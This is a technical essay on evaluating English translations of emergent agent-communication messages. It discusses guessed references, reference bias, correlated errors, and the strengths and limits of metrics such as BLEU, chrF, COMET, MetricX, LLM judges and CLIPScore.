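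With an error rate of 13% and a prior probability of 1%, two "fits" votes raise the probability to only 31%, and a third raises it to 75%. A better prior saves money, and the researchers got one from a model that estimates how well an image and a text match. They paid $0.72 per description to have two raters judge 90 images, whereas having three people label every image would have cost around $600. At that price, testing three descriptions for each of the 355 messages in the largest protocol of the 2018 referential-game experiments would cost less than $800.

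### How many references, and how good

In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) tested how the quality and number of references affect machine-translation metrics. Each English news sentence had four Czech references, two from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from a team of translation scholars. They scored the same machine translations against each reference with six metrics and measured how well the scores agreed with human ratings of single sentences. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do minus the share that it orders the other way.

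The average τ was 0.129 and 0.141 with references from the two standard agencies, 0.154 with the high-quality agency's and 0.147 with the scholars'. The scholars' translations were the best and most expensive, but they often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made them harder for metrics to match with the machine output. Averaging each metric's scores over all four references raised τ to 0.166. In a larger pool that included corrected versions, adding references helped up to about seven. The dataset was small and covered only one language pair, but adding references had a similar effect on most of the metrics.

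Relying on a single reference is risky. In one example, a machine translation of "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" had BLEU scores from 10 to 100, depending on which of 13 good reference translations it was scored against.

The advice about the number of references should carry over to agent messages. It probably matters more there, because guessed references can differ in meaning, while references for a news sentence differ mainly in wording. The advice about quality is harder to apply, because translators at a high-quality agency know both languages well and no writer knows a protocol that well. We have to judge references by the sorting test instead of by the writer's professional reputation. Zouhar and Bojar found that, on a small budget, improving some of the references was better than buying a second one for every sentence. For a protocol, this would mean replacing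 descriptions that fail the test before collecting more for messages that already have a good one.

How one combines several references also matters. Taking the best match worked almost as well as averaging in the Czech experiment (0.165 against 0.166), where every reference was a real translation. But suppose two writers describe "7 7 3" as "something round" and a third writes "a bicycle tyre". Under the best-match rule, a translator that outputs "a bicycle tyre" gets full marks for repeating the one bad guess. Averaging reduces the effect of that guess, so it is safer unless the sorting test has already removed it.

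Writing from pictures instead of sentences also affects quality. *Mitigating Translationese in Low-resource Languages* (Kuwanto, Urua and colleagues, 2024) used storyboards, which are sequences of drawings that each come with an English sentence. For each of Hausa, Ibibio, Swahili and Yorùbá, two native speakers translated the sentences, while two others read the storyboard, waited about an hour, and then described the drawings without the English. Judges preferred the descriptions for fluency and the translations for accuracy, although they agreed only weakly with one another. The describers had read the source text an hour earlier and still lost some of its meaning. Writers of guessed references have never read the source, so their English should be good, but there is much more reason to doubt the content.

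### The human ceiling

If people who look at the same evidence write different sentences, a translator cannot be expected to match all of them. To estimate how much agreement is realistic, one can treat one person's text as if it were a translation and score it against the others'. With *k* writers, and *D_j* for all the texts by writer *j*,

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{score}\big(D_j;\ \text{references without } D_j\big)$$

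The translator also needs to be scored against *k* − 1 references, with each writer left out in turn. Otherwise it has one more reference to match than each human writer had.

Oneata and Kamper (2024), in *Translating speech with just images*, report a ceiling of this kind. They translated spoken Yorùbá descriptions of photographs into English with a system that had learned only from speech paired with images and machine-written captions. Its BLEU scores stand here beside those of human captions, machine captions of the photographs, and a system trained on real translations:

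| Text | 1 reference | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's caption against the others' | 8.32 | 13.95 | 17.84 | 21.59 |
| Machine caption of the photograph | 9.62 | 17.07 | 22.16 | 25.88 |
| Translation, trained on real translations | 15.23 | 18.25 | 19.87 | 21.07 |
| Translation, trained through images | 6.10 | 9.54 | 12.28 | 14.22 |

A person who describes the photograph competently gets a BLEU score of only 21.59 when four other people's descriptions are the references. The image-trained system scores 14.22, which would be terrible for news translation but is 66% of the human score here. With one reference the figure is 73%, so the percentage means little without the number of references. It also needs a lower bound, because stock caption phrases earn some points without conveying any meaning.

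"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because systems can score above it. The machine captions did so with any number of references. Oneata and Kamper suggest that this is because BLEU rewards simple descriptions, much as MILAN probably benefited from typical ones. The system trained on real translations beat the human captions with up to three references because its input was the spoken Yorùbá version of one particular caption, which was always among its references. A score above the ceiling can therefore come from bland text or from real knowledge of the source, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

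A ceiling measured on one dataset also does not apply to another. The translations of agent messages by Levy and colleagues had average BLEU scores between 6.08 and 9.21, depending on the game. The best of these is 43% of the human score of 21.59, but higher than the human score of 8.32. Neither comparison is valid, because the photographs, captions and calculation all differ. Levy and colleagues took the best of five scores against single captions, whereas BLEU with four references pools the matches from all of them. A proper ceiling would require leaving out one of the MSCOCO captions, then scoring both that caption and the translation by their best match among the remaining captions.

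The same writers can produce very different ceilings for different texts. In *Assessing Human Translations from French to Bambara for Machine Learning*, Leventhal, Tapo and colleagues (2020) had no references, so they scored seven people's translations against each other. The best-matching pair reached a BLEU score of 0.408 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for news and 0.645 for a Wikipedia article. The samples were tiny. Part of the disagreement was unrelated to meaning, because translators spelled names differently and wrote numbers as words or as digits. The researchers expected stricter instructions to raise the scores considerably.

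Instructions could raise the ceiling for guessed references in the same way, even if nobody understood the protocol any better. A low ceiling is a useful warning that the writers saw too little or that the message has no clear English meaning, but a high ceiling shows only that they made the same guess. The sorting test may still show that guess to be wrong.

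## How a reference biases the score, and what a guessed reference adds

A reference expresses a meaning in one particular set of words. *Reference bias* is the tendency of metrics and judges to favour translations that resemble that wording. BLEU has this bias by construction, which is why it gave zero to an accurate description of a giraffe in different words. Human judges can show it too, even though people can recognise a paraphrase. This matters a lot for agent messages, because a judge who cannot read the message may have only the reference to go by.

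### The same translations with four references

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had human judges rate 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Four teams of professional translators had each translated the same sentences into English, giving four references per sentence. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, rated all 100 machine translations without seeing the Chinese, and each group used a different team's reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five more judges, who knew both languages, rated the translations against the Chinese source. The researchers picked sentences where the machine output was much closer to some references than to others, so any bias should be larger here than in an ordinary test set.

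They measured agreement between pairs of judges with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Weighted kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

| Pairs of judges | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference | 0.197 | 0.373 |
| Different references | 0.163 | 0.330 |
| Chinese source, no reference | 0.190 | 0.336 |

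Judges agreed slightly more when they had the same reference, and Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases them. "Strongly" seems too much for a difference of 0.04, especially as the judges agreed rather poorly in every condition. The average ratings differ more:

| Reference | Average rating (1 to 5) | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
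| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Every group rated the same translations. The group with reference 4 gave the highest ratings, although that reference had the least overlap with the translations as measured by BLEU. If judges simply rewarded shared words, that group should have given the lowest ratings. Four references are too few to prove much, but something other than shared wording seems to have influenced the ratings.

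One of the examples suggests what it might be. The machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you":

| Reference | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 |
| "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 |
| "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 |
| "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 |

Fomicheva and Specia treat all four references as having the same meaning, and the lower ratings as a penalty for different wording. But "not everything is up to you" implies that some things are, while the machine translation implies that nothing is. A judge who takes that reference literally has a good reason to deduct points, so part of the apparent bias could be a fair response to a difference in meaning.

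### The reply of 2017

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed these ratings and found mistakes in the statistics. The 2016 conclusion rested on confidence intervals for the two average kappas, which did not overlap. Such intervals normally come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement and each as large as the original, and measuring how much the average varies. The original code drew only 20 pairs of judges at a time, although there were 40 pairs with the same reference and 150 with different ones. It drew them without replacement, repeated this only 50 times, and computed intervals that were too narrow even for those samples. After Ma and colleagues corrected these mistakes, the intervals overlapped.

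They also doubted that the references had caused the differences in average ratings. The averages of the four groups span 0.76 points, but among judges with the same reference, the gap between the highest and lowest judge's average ranged from 0.55 to 0.97 points. This comparison isn't quite fair, because an average over five judges should vary less than one judge's average. If the gaps within groups came from temperament alone, the averages of four random groups of five judges should typically span about 0.3 points. A span of 0.76 is hard to explain by chance, so the references probably did affect how generous the judges were.

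Ma and colleagues then ran a better experiment, in which professional translators corrected the machine translation while seeing the source but no reference. The corrected text differed from the machine translation only where the translator had found something wrong, so judges had almost no harmless differences in wording to penalize. Crowd workers rated every translation with the corrected text as the reference in one run and an ordinary reference in another, with at least 15 ratings per translation in each run.

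The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese–English translations and at 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU scores computed with the ordinary references correlated with the ratings made against the corrected text at only 0.399 and 0.588, respectively. Human judges therefore depended much less on the wording of the reference than BLEU did.

In each language pair, one translation stood out because it scored well against the corrected text but badly against the ordinary reference. The Chinese–English case came from a mistake in the reference. In the English–Spanish case, the machine translation and the reference were both acceptable translations of "a straightforward man", but they differed in meaning. The machine translation was "un hombre sencillo" (a simple, unpretentious man), and the reference was "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man).

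The two papers disagree partly because of the statistical errors and partly because they measured different things. Fomicheva and Specia looked at whether a rating depends on the reference, while Ma and colleagues looked at whether the reference changes which translations come out well. A reference that made every judge half a point harsher would change the average ratings but not the correlations. So there is no good evidence that judges favour a translation for sharing words with the reference, at least when enough judges' ratings are averaged. The reference may still make them harsher or more generous, which matters if different translators are rated against different references. A reference with a wrong or merely different meaning can also mislead them about a particular translation.

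This result is the less convenient one for guessed references. People can mostly ignore differences in wording, but when the reference is all they have, they can't tell when its meaning is wrong.

### References that sound like translations

Human translations often keep traces of the source language in their word order and vocabulary, which linguists call *translationese*. Machine translations do too, so they can score higher by matching a reference on phrasing that has little to do with accuracy. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to remove this advantage by asking linguists to paraphrase the German references of a WMT test set as much as possible without changing the meaning. One headline described bells falling silent "as churches in Harlem struggle", and a paraphrase turned this into the German for "The problems in Harlem's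 churches silence the bells of St. Martin". The linguists were told to change as much as possible because they had made only minor changes in a pilot without that instruction.

With the paraphrases as references, BLEU scores for the seven best systems fell from 42–46 to 13–15. But the scores ranked the 22 systems more like people did, with Kendall's τ rising from 0.72 to 0.79. On the previous year's test set, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The rankings improved even though raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). Freitag and colleagues suspect the paraphrases were rated lower partly because free translations are harder to rate.

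Three further systems show the bias more clearly. One learned only from ordinary parallel text, while the other two used additional German text to sound more natural:

| | Parallel text only | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

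The worst system scored highest against the standard reference. Scoring against the paraphrased reference put the systems in the right order, although the differences are too small to rely on much. More importantly, it removed a misleading lead of up to five points.

Freitag and colleagues also checked which four-token sequences the winning system of 2019 shared with each kind of reference. The most frequent match with the standard reference was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases had more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

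A guessed reference cannot inherit word order from a message that nobody can read, but it can still contain stock phrases. The translator that output "a giraffe stands next to a zebra" got much of its BLEU score from "stands next to a", which fits a huge number of photographs. If the reference were "a tall tree with a giraffe beside it", that credit would disappear. Paraphrasing the reference therefore seems worth trying for agent messages, particularly when the translator has learned its English from captions. A paraphrase can shift the meaning, so it should go through the same sorting test as the original description, and even a careful paraphrase will not correct a wrong guess.

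### What happens when the reference is wrong

Adequacy is a relation between a translation and its source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a score computed without the source cannot establish it. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If the reference uses the Mohan reading, a translation that keeps the ambiguity or uses the Ravi reading will look wrong even though the source allows it. A translation and a reference can also share a reading that the source does not support, and comparing them will not reveal the problem. Similarly, a reference that names a tyre for "7 7 3" fixes a meaning that the message leaves open.

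Some metrics take both the source and the reference as input, so they could in principle notice that a reference is wrong. To see how much each input matters, Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions. They replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example, and measured how much worse the score became. They did this for COMET and two newer learned metrics:

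| Metric | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.042 | 0.435 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 9.2 | 12.4 | 1.3 |

The scales differ, so only the ratios are comparable between rows. COMET's score barely changes when the source is unrelated to the translation. The newer metrics use the source much more, and MetricX depended about equally on the source and the reference when it scored translations out of English. It makes sense for a metric to learn to rely on the reference if the references in its training data were nearly always right, but this reliance becomes harmful when the reference is wrong.

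Errors in real references are also subtler than an unrelated reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the human references that WMT's annotators had checked for errors between 2022 and 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one error, though the range partly reflects how strict the annotators were. The researchers then swapped names in another set of references, for example "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso", and used the altered references to rank nine translation systems. For XCOMET and MetricX, the swap reversed the order of one to three of the 36 pairs of systems.

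Annotators could count those errors because they could read the source. Gain and colleagues recommend judging adequacy mainly by comparison with the source and using references only as supporting evidence. For a protocol, the closest substitute for a readable source is the record of which inputs trigger a message and how the receiver responds.

### When the guessers and the translator make the same mistake

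Adding professional references covers more acceptable wordings of a sentence, but this does not always help as much as it did in the Czech experiment. Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU did worse with all four of their references (τ = 0.75) than with a single paraphrased one (0.79), because matches with stock phrases in the standard references still counted. Zouhar and Bojar also had bilingual people correct the references. Even laypeople's corrections improved the metrics' agreement with human ratings, but such corrections are not an option for a protocol.

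Guessed references can also differ in meaning, but adding more guessers still helps if they make different mistakes. If each guesser is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three guessers and 84% with five. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time however many guessers there are, and their agreement makes the references look better than they are.

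There is good reason to expect people and the translator to make some of the same mistakes. A message may express a low-level property of the pictures, as the symbols Bouchacourt and Baroni studied seemed to. People who look at the pictures behind such a message will tend to look for objects, and several may choose the same one. A translator that learned English from human captions has learned to describe pictures in the same way, so it may well name that object too.

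A small calculation shows how this can affect a score. Suppose each message has one of ten possible meanings, and the guessed reference is right 70% of the time. Translator A is right 50% of the time, and its errors are independent of the guessers' errors. Translator B is right 40% of the time, but whenever it and the guessers are both wrong, they give the same wrong meaning. A perfect metric for comparing meanings counts how often each translator matches the reference.

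A match happens either when both are right or when both are wrong in the same way. With *g* for the share of correct guesses, *t* for the share of correct translations and *s* for the probability that two wrong answers coincide,

$$P(\text{match}) = g\,t + (1-g)(1-t)\,s$$

This assumes that a translator is no more likely to fail on the messages the guessers got wrong than on the others. For A, a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong meanings, so *s* is 1/9. For B, *s* is 1.

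| Step | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 0.15 × 1/9 = 0.017 | 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 |
| Matches the reference | **0.367** | **0.46** |
| Actually right | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The worse translator scores nine points higher, and 39% of its matches are on wrong meanings. A perfect translator would score 70%, while one that reproduced the guesses would score 100%. With errors shared this fully, the guesses would have to be right more than 84% of the time for A, the better translator, to score higher. A bigger test set would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

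Assuming that B always makes the same mistake as the guessers is extreme. B overtakes A once *s* is above 0.48. No one has measured *s* for guessers and translators of agent messages, but in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured it for pairs of language models, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choices. With *s* at 0.42, B would match the reference in 35.6% of cases, so A would still win, but its ten-point advantage would shrink to one point.

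The formula probably favors A too much, because a message that is hard for the guessers is likely to be hard for B too. If B failed on every message that the guessers got wrong, it would match them in 40% + 30% × 0.42, or about 53% of cases, and would easily beat A.

The same study shows this effect in actual scores. The researchers used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because the key marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. A translator that understands a protocol better than the guessers do would also score too low against their reference.

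Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that actually detects 80% of infected patients and is compared with a reference test that detects only half of them. If the two tests miss patients independently, the comparison gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results are correlated at 0.4 among infected patients, it gives 96%.

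In practice, guessers will share some mistakes and not others. For *n* guessers whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent guessers they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.206 among ten language models that judged pairs of answers, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, three guessers would be worth about two independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than five. Using different model families and prompts did not remove the shared errors, so replacing human guessers with a varied panel of language models would not obviously solve the problem.

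### Checks that would expose translator B

The easiest check is to split the score by how each reference did in the sorting test. In the example, A matches 50% of the correct references and B matches 40%, so they rank A and B in the right order. On the incorrect references, A matches about 6% and B matches 60%. A translator that agrees more with incorrect references than with correct ones has almost certainly picked up the guessers' mistakes. The check works only if the sorting test includes the near misses needed to catch the incorrect references.

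One can also skip the references and give the people who do the sorting the translations themselves. They read A's or B's translation of a message and pick the inputs they think trigger it. This compares translations with the sender's behaviour, so B gains nothing from agreeing with the guessers. If the translators' successes are independent, the ten-point difference in the example has a standard error of about seven points with 100 messages, so this test would need about 200 for the difference to be twice its standard error.

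References from a source that makes different errors provide another check. A program could search for simple visual properties, such as brightness or the direction of edges, that separate the triggering inputs from the rest, and turn the best one into a sentence. These descriptions may be worse than the human ones overall, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If B wins with the human references and loses with the program's, at least one set is biasing the comparison, and the messages to investigate are those where the two sets disagree. Merging the two sets and trusting the resulting score would be risky. In the typhoid example, a composite reference mostly removed the inflation from errors shared with the first reference test, but made a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appear to detect only 53% of cases.

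Finally, researchers can write a protocol themselves, so that they know what every message means. They program a sender to use some messages for kinds of objects, some for odd groups such as tyres and dinner plates, and some for low-level properties such as the brighter of two pictures. Guessers who don't know the rules write references from examples, and the researchers train each translator on the messages in its usual way. They can then count how often the guesses are right, how often each translator is right and how often their mistakes coincide, which gives all three numbers in the formula. But this method covers only the kinds of meaning that the researchers thought of, and trained agents may use others.

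## Choosing an automatic metric

Most evidence on the accuracy of automatic metrics comes from WMT, where every translation has a source text in a human language. For agent messages, a metric can use only the translation, the guessed references and sometimes the sender's pictures, so a good result at WMT is useful here only if the metric also works without the source.

### What the WMT tests found

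The newest results, from October 2026, favour large language models as judges. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduce them for eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which rated translations from the source alone, agreed with people better than any string-overlap, embedding-based or older learned metric on their list, at both the system and the segment level. For 2025, Lavie and colleagues averaged each metric's results over the 14 language pairs with references:

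| Metric | Input besides the translation | 2025 systems | 2025 segments | 2026 systems | 2026 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| YiSi-1 | reference | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | source, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi | source | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
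| GPT-4.1 as judge | source | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | source | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

YiSi-1 matches words by their vectors, like BERTScore, and gives rare words more weight. At the system level, random guessing would score about 0.5. The two segment columns use different measures, so they can't be compared. The 2025 measure is how often a metric ranks two translations of the same passage in the same order as people do. The 2026 measure, which DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) introduced, also accounts for how far apart the two scores are.

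On single segments in 2025, GPT-4.1 did worse than BLEU and slightly worse than a control metric that saw only the translation (0.494). A year later the best language models led at both levels. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from better models, because the languages, the segment measure and WMT's way of producing references had also changed.

The choice of model matters a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same prompt as GPT-4.1, scored only 0.663 and 0.269 in 2025. In 2026, a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chrF at both levels. An elaborate prompt seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash check each translation against a rubric of error types and got 0.920 and 0.744, almost the same as the official entry that used this model.

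References still helped in 2025. TASER, a metric built on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.846 on systems and 0.549 on segments with references, compared with 0.833 and 0.499 without. But WMT always supplies the source, so its results don't show how well a language model would judge a translation from a guessed reference alone.

### Why simple metrics did well in 2025

COMET-22 and other learned metrics had beaten string overlap in earlier years, so the organisers were surprised when string overlap did better in 2025. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes without settling on one: the texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were longer and fewer than before, and the added languages brought a wider range of translation quality. The system-level measure probably did not cause the result, because replacing it with plain pairwise accuracy changed chrF's score only from 0.789 to 0.783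 and COMET-22's from 0.709 to 0.701.

Part of the explanation is that some translation systems had used metrics during training or to choose among several outputs. This can raise a system's score without making its translations better. When the organisers kept only systems that were unlikely to have done this, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, while BLEU and chrF hardly changed. That put COMET-22 level with BLEU (0.769) but still behind chrF (0.786).

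Metrics of different classes can also rank the same two systems in opposite orders. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in its automatic scores for English to Egyptian Arabic. The learned metric XCOMET gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.267, while GPT-4.1 as judge gave them 75.0 and 84.5. Shy-hunyuan-MT may have been tuned to XCOMET, but GPT-4.1 may also give higher scores to the style of other large models.

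Developers of a translator for agent messages can cause the same problem without any special training, for example by picking the training run with the highest BLEU score out of twenty. They should then report the final result with a different metric, on messages that weren't used to choose the run.

Segment length is another reason not to copy the 2025 ranking. Kocmi and colleagues report that segments had about 100 words, which leaves plenty of room for a missed synonym in one place to be offset by a match in another. A caption may have eight words. One can see the effect by computing chrF for the two giraffe sentences that BLEU scored 0.70 and zero. chrF averages precision *P* and recall *R* over runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and gives recall more weight:

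$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The reference is still "a giraffe stands next to a tall tree".

| Output | P | R | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a giraffe stands next to a zebra" | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| "one giraffe standing beside an enormous tree" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The accurate paraphrase gets some credit this time, but the sentence with the imaginary zebra still scores much higher. Good results on paragraphs are therefore weak evidence of how chrF would do on captions.

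String overlap also suffers most when references are poor. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In the first group, of five pairs, people had ranked the references above every machine translation. In the second, of three pairs, the references had placed in the middle. System-level scores were lower in the second group by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. The two groups differ in other ways too. Several small language models, which used no reference, scored up to 0.2 higher in the second group, perhaps because they know Russian, Chinese and German better than Icelandic or Estonian. Even so, the results are a concern for guessed references, which can be wrong in ways that a professional translation rarely is.

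### Learned metrics on unfamiliar text

The language model inside a learned metric was trained on text in many languages, but the human ratings used to train the metric cover far fewer languages and subjects. The metric can learn patterns that predict these ratings without reflecting quality. For example, if most translations into a small language got low ratings, the metric may give even good translations into that language low scores.

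Lavie and colleagues cite two 2024 studies led by Vilém Zouhar as evidence of such failures. One found that metrics trained on ratings lost much more accuracy on biomedical texts than string-overlap metrics did, and more than embedding-based metrics not trained on ratings. Similar caution led Kocmi and colleagues to use only chrF++, which adds short runs of words to chrF, to rank WMT's translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai before the human ratings came in. They acknowledged that chrF++ often agrees poorly with human judgments, but nobody knew whether the learned metrics worked at all for these languages.

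More encouraging evidence comes from Esperanto, which was absent from the ratings used to train COMET and MetricX. de Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, translated 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto with three systems. One annotator per direction picked the best and the worst of the three translations. The pairwise accuracy of each metric was:

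| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52% | 67% |
| chrF++ | 56% | 67% |
| COMET | 60% | 71% |
| MetricX | 66% | 71% |

The learned metrics did best in both directions. With fewer than 300 comparisons per direction, each figure has a standard error of almost three points, so MetricX's lead into Esperanto is fairly convincing, but the lead of both learned metrics into Spanish could be chance. The two authors also did the annotation themselves. More importantly, both metrics had a head start that they would not have with an agent-invented protocol, because their underlying language models were trained on Esperanto text before they were trained on ratings, and much of Esperanto's vocabulary resembles that of Spanish or Italian.

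But a metric that compares a translation with a reference doesn't need to process the protocol, since both texts are in English. The kind of English is unfamiliar, though. WMT's data consist mainly of news, speeches, stories and social media posts, while a translator of agent messages may write "a giraffe stands next to a zebra" and have it compared with "something tall". I expect the Esperanto result to be a better guide to the problem of an unfamiliar language, and the biomedical result a better guide to the problem of an unfamiliar kind of English, though neither test involved captions.

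Automatic metrics can also miss unusual errors. In 2025, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified the English–Serbian translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. A second human annotator achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86%, compared with 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF.

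MetricX was trained partly on artificial examples of fluent translations that have nothing to do with the source, as *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes. This prepares it somewhat for a similar mistake, in which a translator produces a good caption for the wrong picture. That mistake is harder to detect, though, because captions of different pictures often share half their words.

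### Why metrics that need the source fail

COMETKiwi and most language-model judges would treat the message "22 2 0" as three numbers. They would still return a score, but it could only reflect how plausible the English looks. The agents are the only networks that have learned the protocol, and they haven't learned English.

Teaching a metric the protocol amounts to building a second translator, whether the metric is trained on messages paired with captions or is a language model with a few hundred such pairs in its prompt. Its scores would depend on its own inferences about the protocol, which could be wrong in the same ways as those of the translator being scored.

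COMET-22 takes a source as well as a reference. A researcher could enter the agent's message as the source, leave the field empty or copy the reference into it. Gain and colleagues found that an unrelated source barely changes COMET's score, so the choice may not matter much, but they used sources in human languages. Researchers should try at least two of these options and report whether the ranking of translators changes.

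MetricX is a cleaner option because it can score a translation from the reference alone, in which case it measures only how well the translation agrees with the guess. The developers trained MetricX-24 as a single model on examples with both the source and the reference, examples without the reference and examples without the source. For MetricX-25, they used examples without the source only in the first of two training stages. Juraska and colleagues report that this did not significantly harm scoring from the reference alone.

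### Scoring a translation against the picture

When the sender sees pictures, a metric can compare the translation with the picture instead of the message. CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2021 for judging image captions, does this with CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts. One network turns the image into a vector *v* and the other turns the text into a vector *t*. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

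$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(v, t),\, 0)$$

No human reference is necessary, so a wrong guess cannot distort the score. But CLIPScore adopts the input standard. Take "7 7 3", the message for tyres, clocks and dinner plates, and suppose that CLIP produces these invented cosines:

| Translation | Tyre | Clock | Plate | Brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a bicycle tyre" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
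| "something round" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

When the sender has seen the tyre, the translation "a bicycle tyre" gets a CLIPScore of 0.75 and "something round" gets 0.60, even though the message does not distinguish tyres from clocks.

To apply the use standard, one can treat CLIP as a listener that has to choose among the candidate pictures:

$$p(i \mid t) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,\,t)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(v_j,\,t)}}$$

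Here *s* determines how strongly small differences between cosines affect the listener's probabilities. With *s* at 100, the value CLIP uses, a listener given "a bicycle tyre" assigns over 99.9% of the probability to the tyre. Given "something round", it assigns about 33% to each of the three round objects and 0.6% to the brick. If the agents' receiver, given "7 7 3", also divides its choices equally among the round objects, "something round" matches its behaviour much better. The method needs calibration, because at this setting a difference of only 0.01 between two cosines makes one picture 2.7 times as likely as the other. A small set of choices by people who read the same English texts would be enough to pick a more realistic *s*.

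A neural listener can also understand English differently from people. In *Communication breakdown* (2022), Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues gave captions to a neural listener that had to find the right image among very similar ones. Some captions came from people who had seen the alternatives and tried to tell the images apart, and others came from a captioning network that had seen only the target. The listener found the image much more often with the machine-written captions, but people given the same captions performed almost at chance. The captions apparently contained cues that a network could use but people could not.

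A translator could get a high CLIPScore with English that tells people very little. This is more likely if its developers trained it to raise that score, or if the agents use the same vision network that does the scoring. Using a different network for scoring reduces the second risk. A better check is to have people choose pictures based on a sample of the translations, and see whether their accuracy ranks the translators in the same order as CLIPScore.

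CLIPScore is also unsuitable for messages that compare pictures. It scores a text against one picture at a time, so it can't be used to check whether "the brighter one" is true.

### Which metric for which protocol

For discrete messages with several references that have passed the sorting test, chrF averaged over the references is a reasonable baseline because it takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it. I would also give the translation and the references to a strong language model and ask it to mark missing and added information separately. If the reference is "something round", then "a bicycle tyre" adds information, while "an object" leaves some out. A single similarity score doesn't distinguish these errors. Language models' scores vary from run to run, so averaging several runs is worthwhile. When Zheng and colleagues scored the same translations ten times with their rubric,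 the standard deviation of each translation's scores averaged 3.3 points out of 100.

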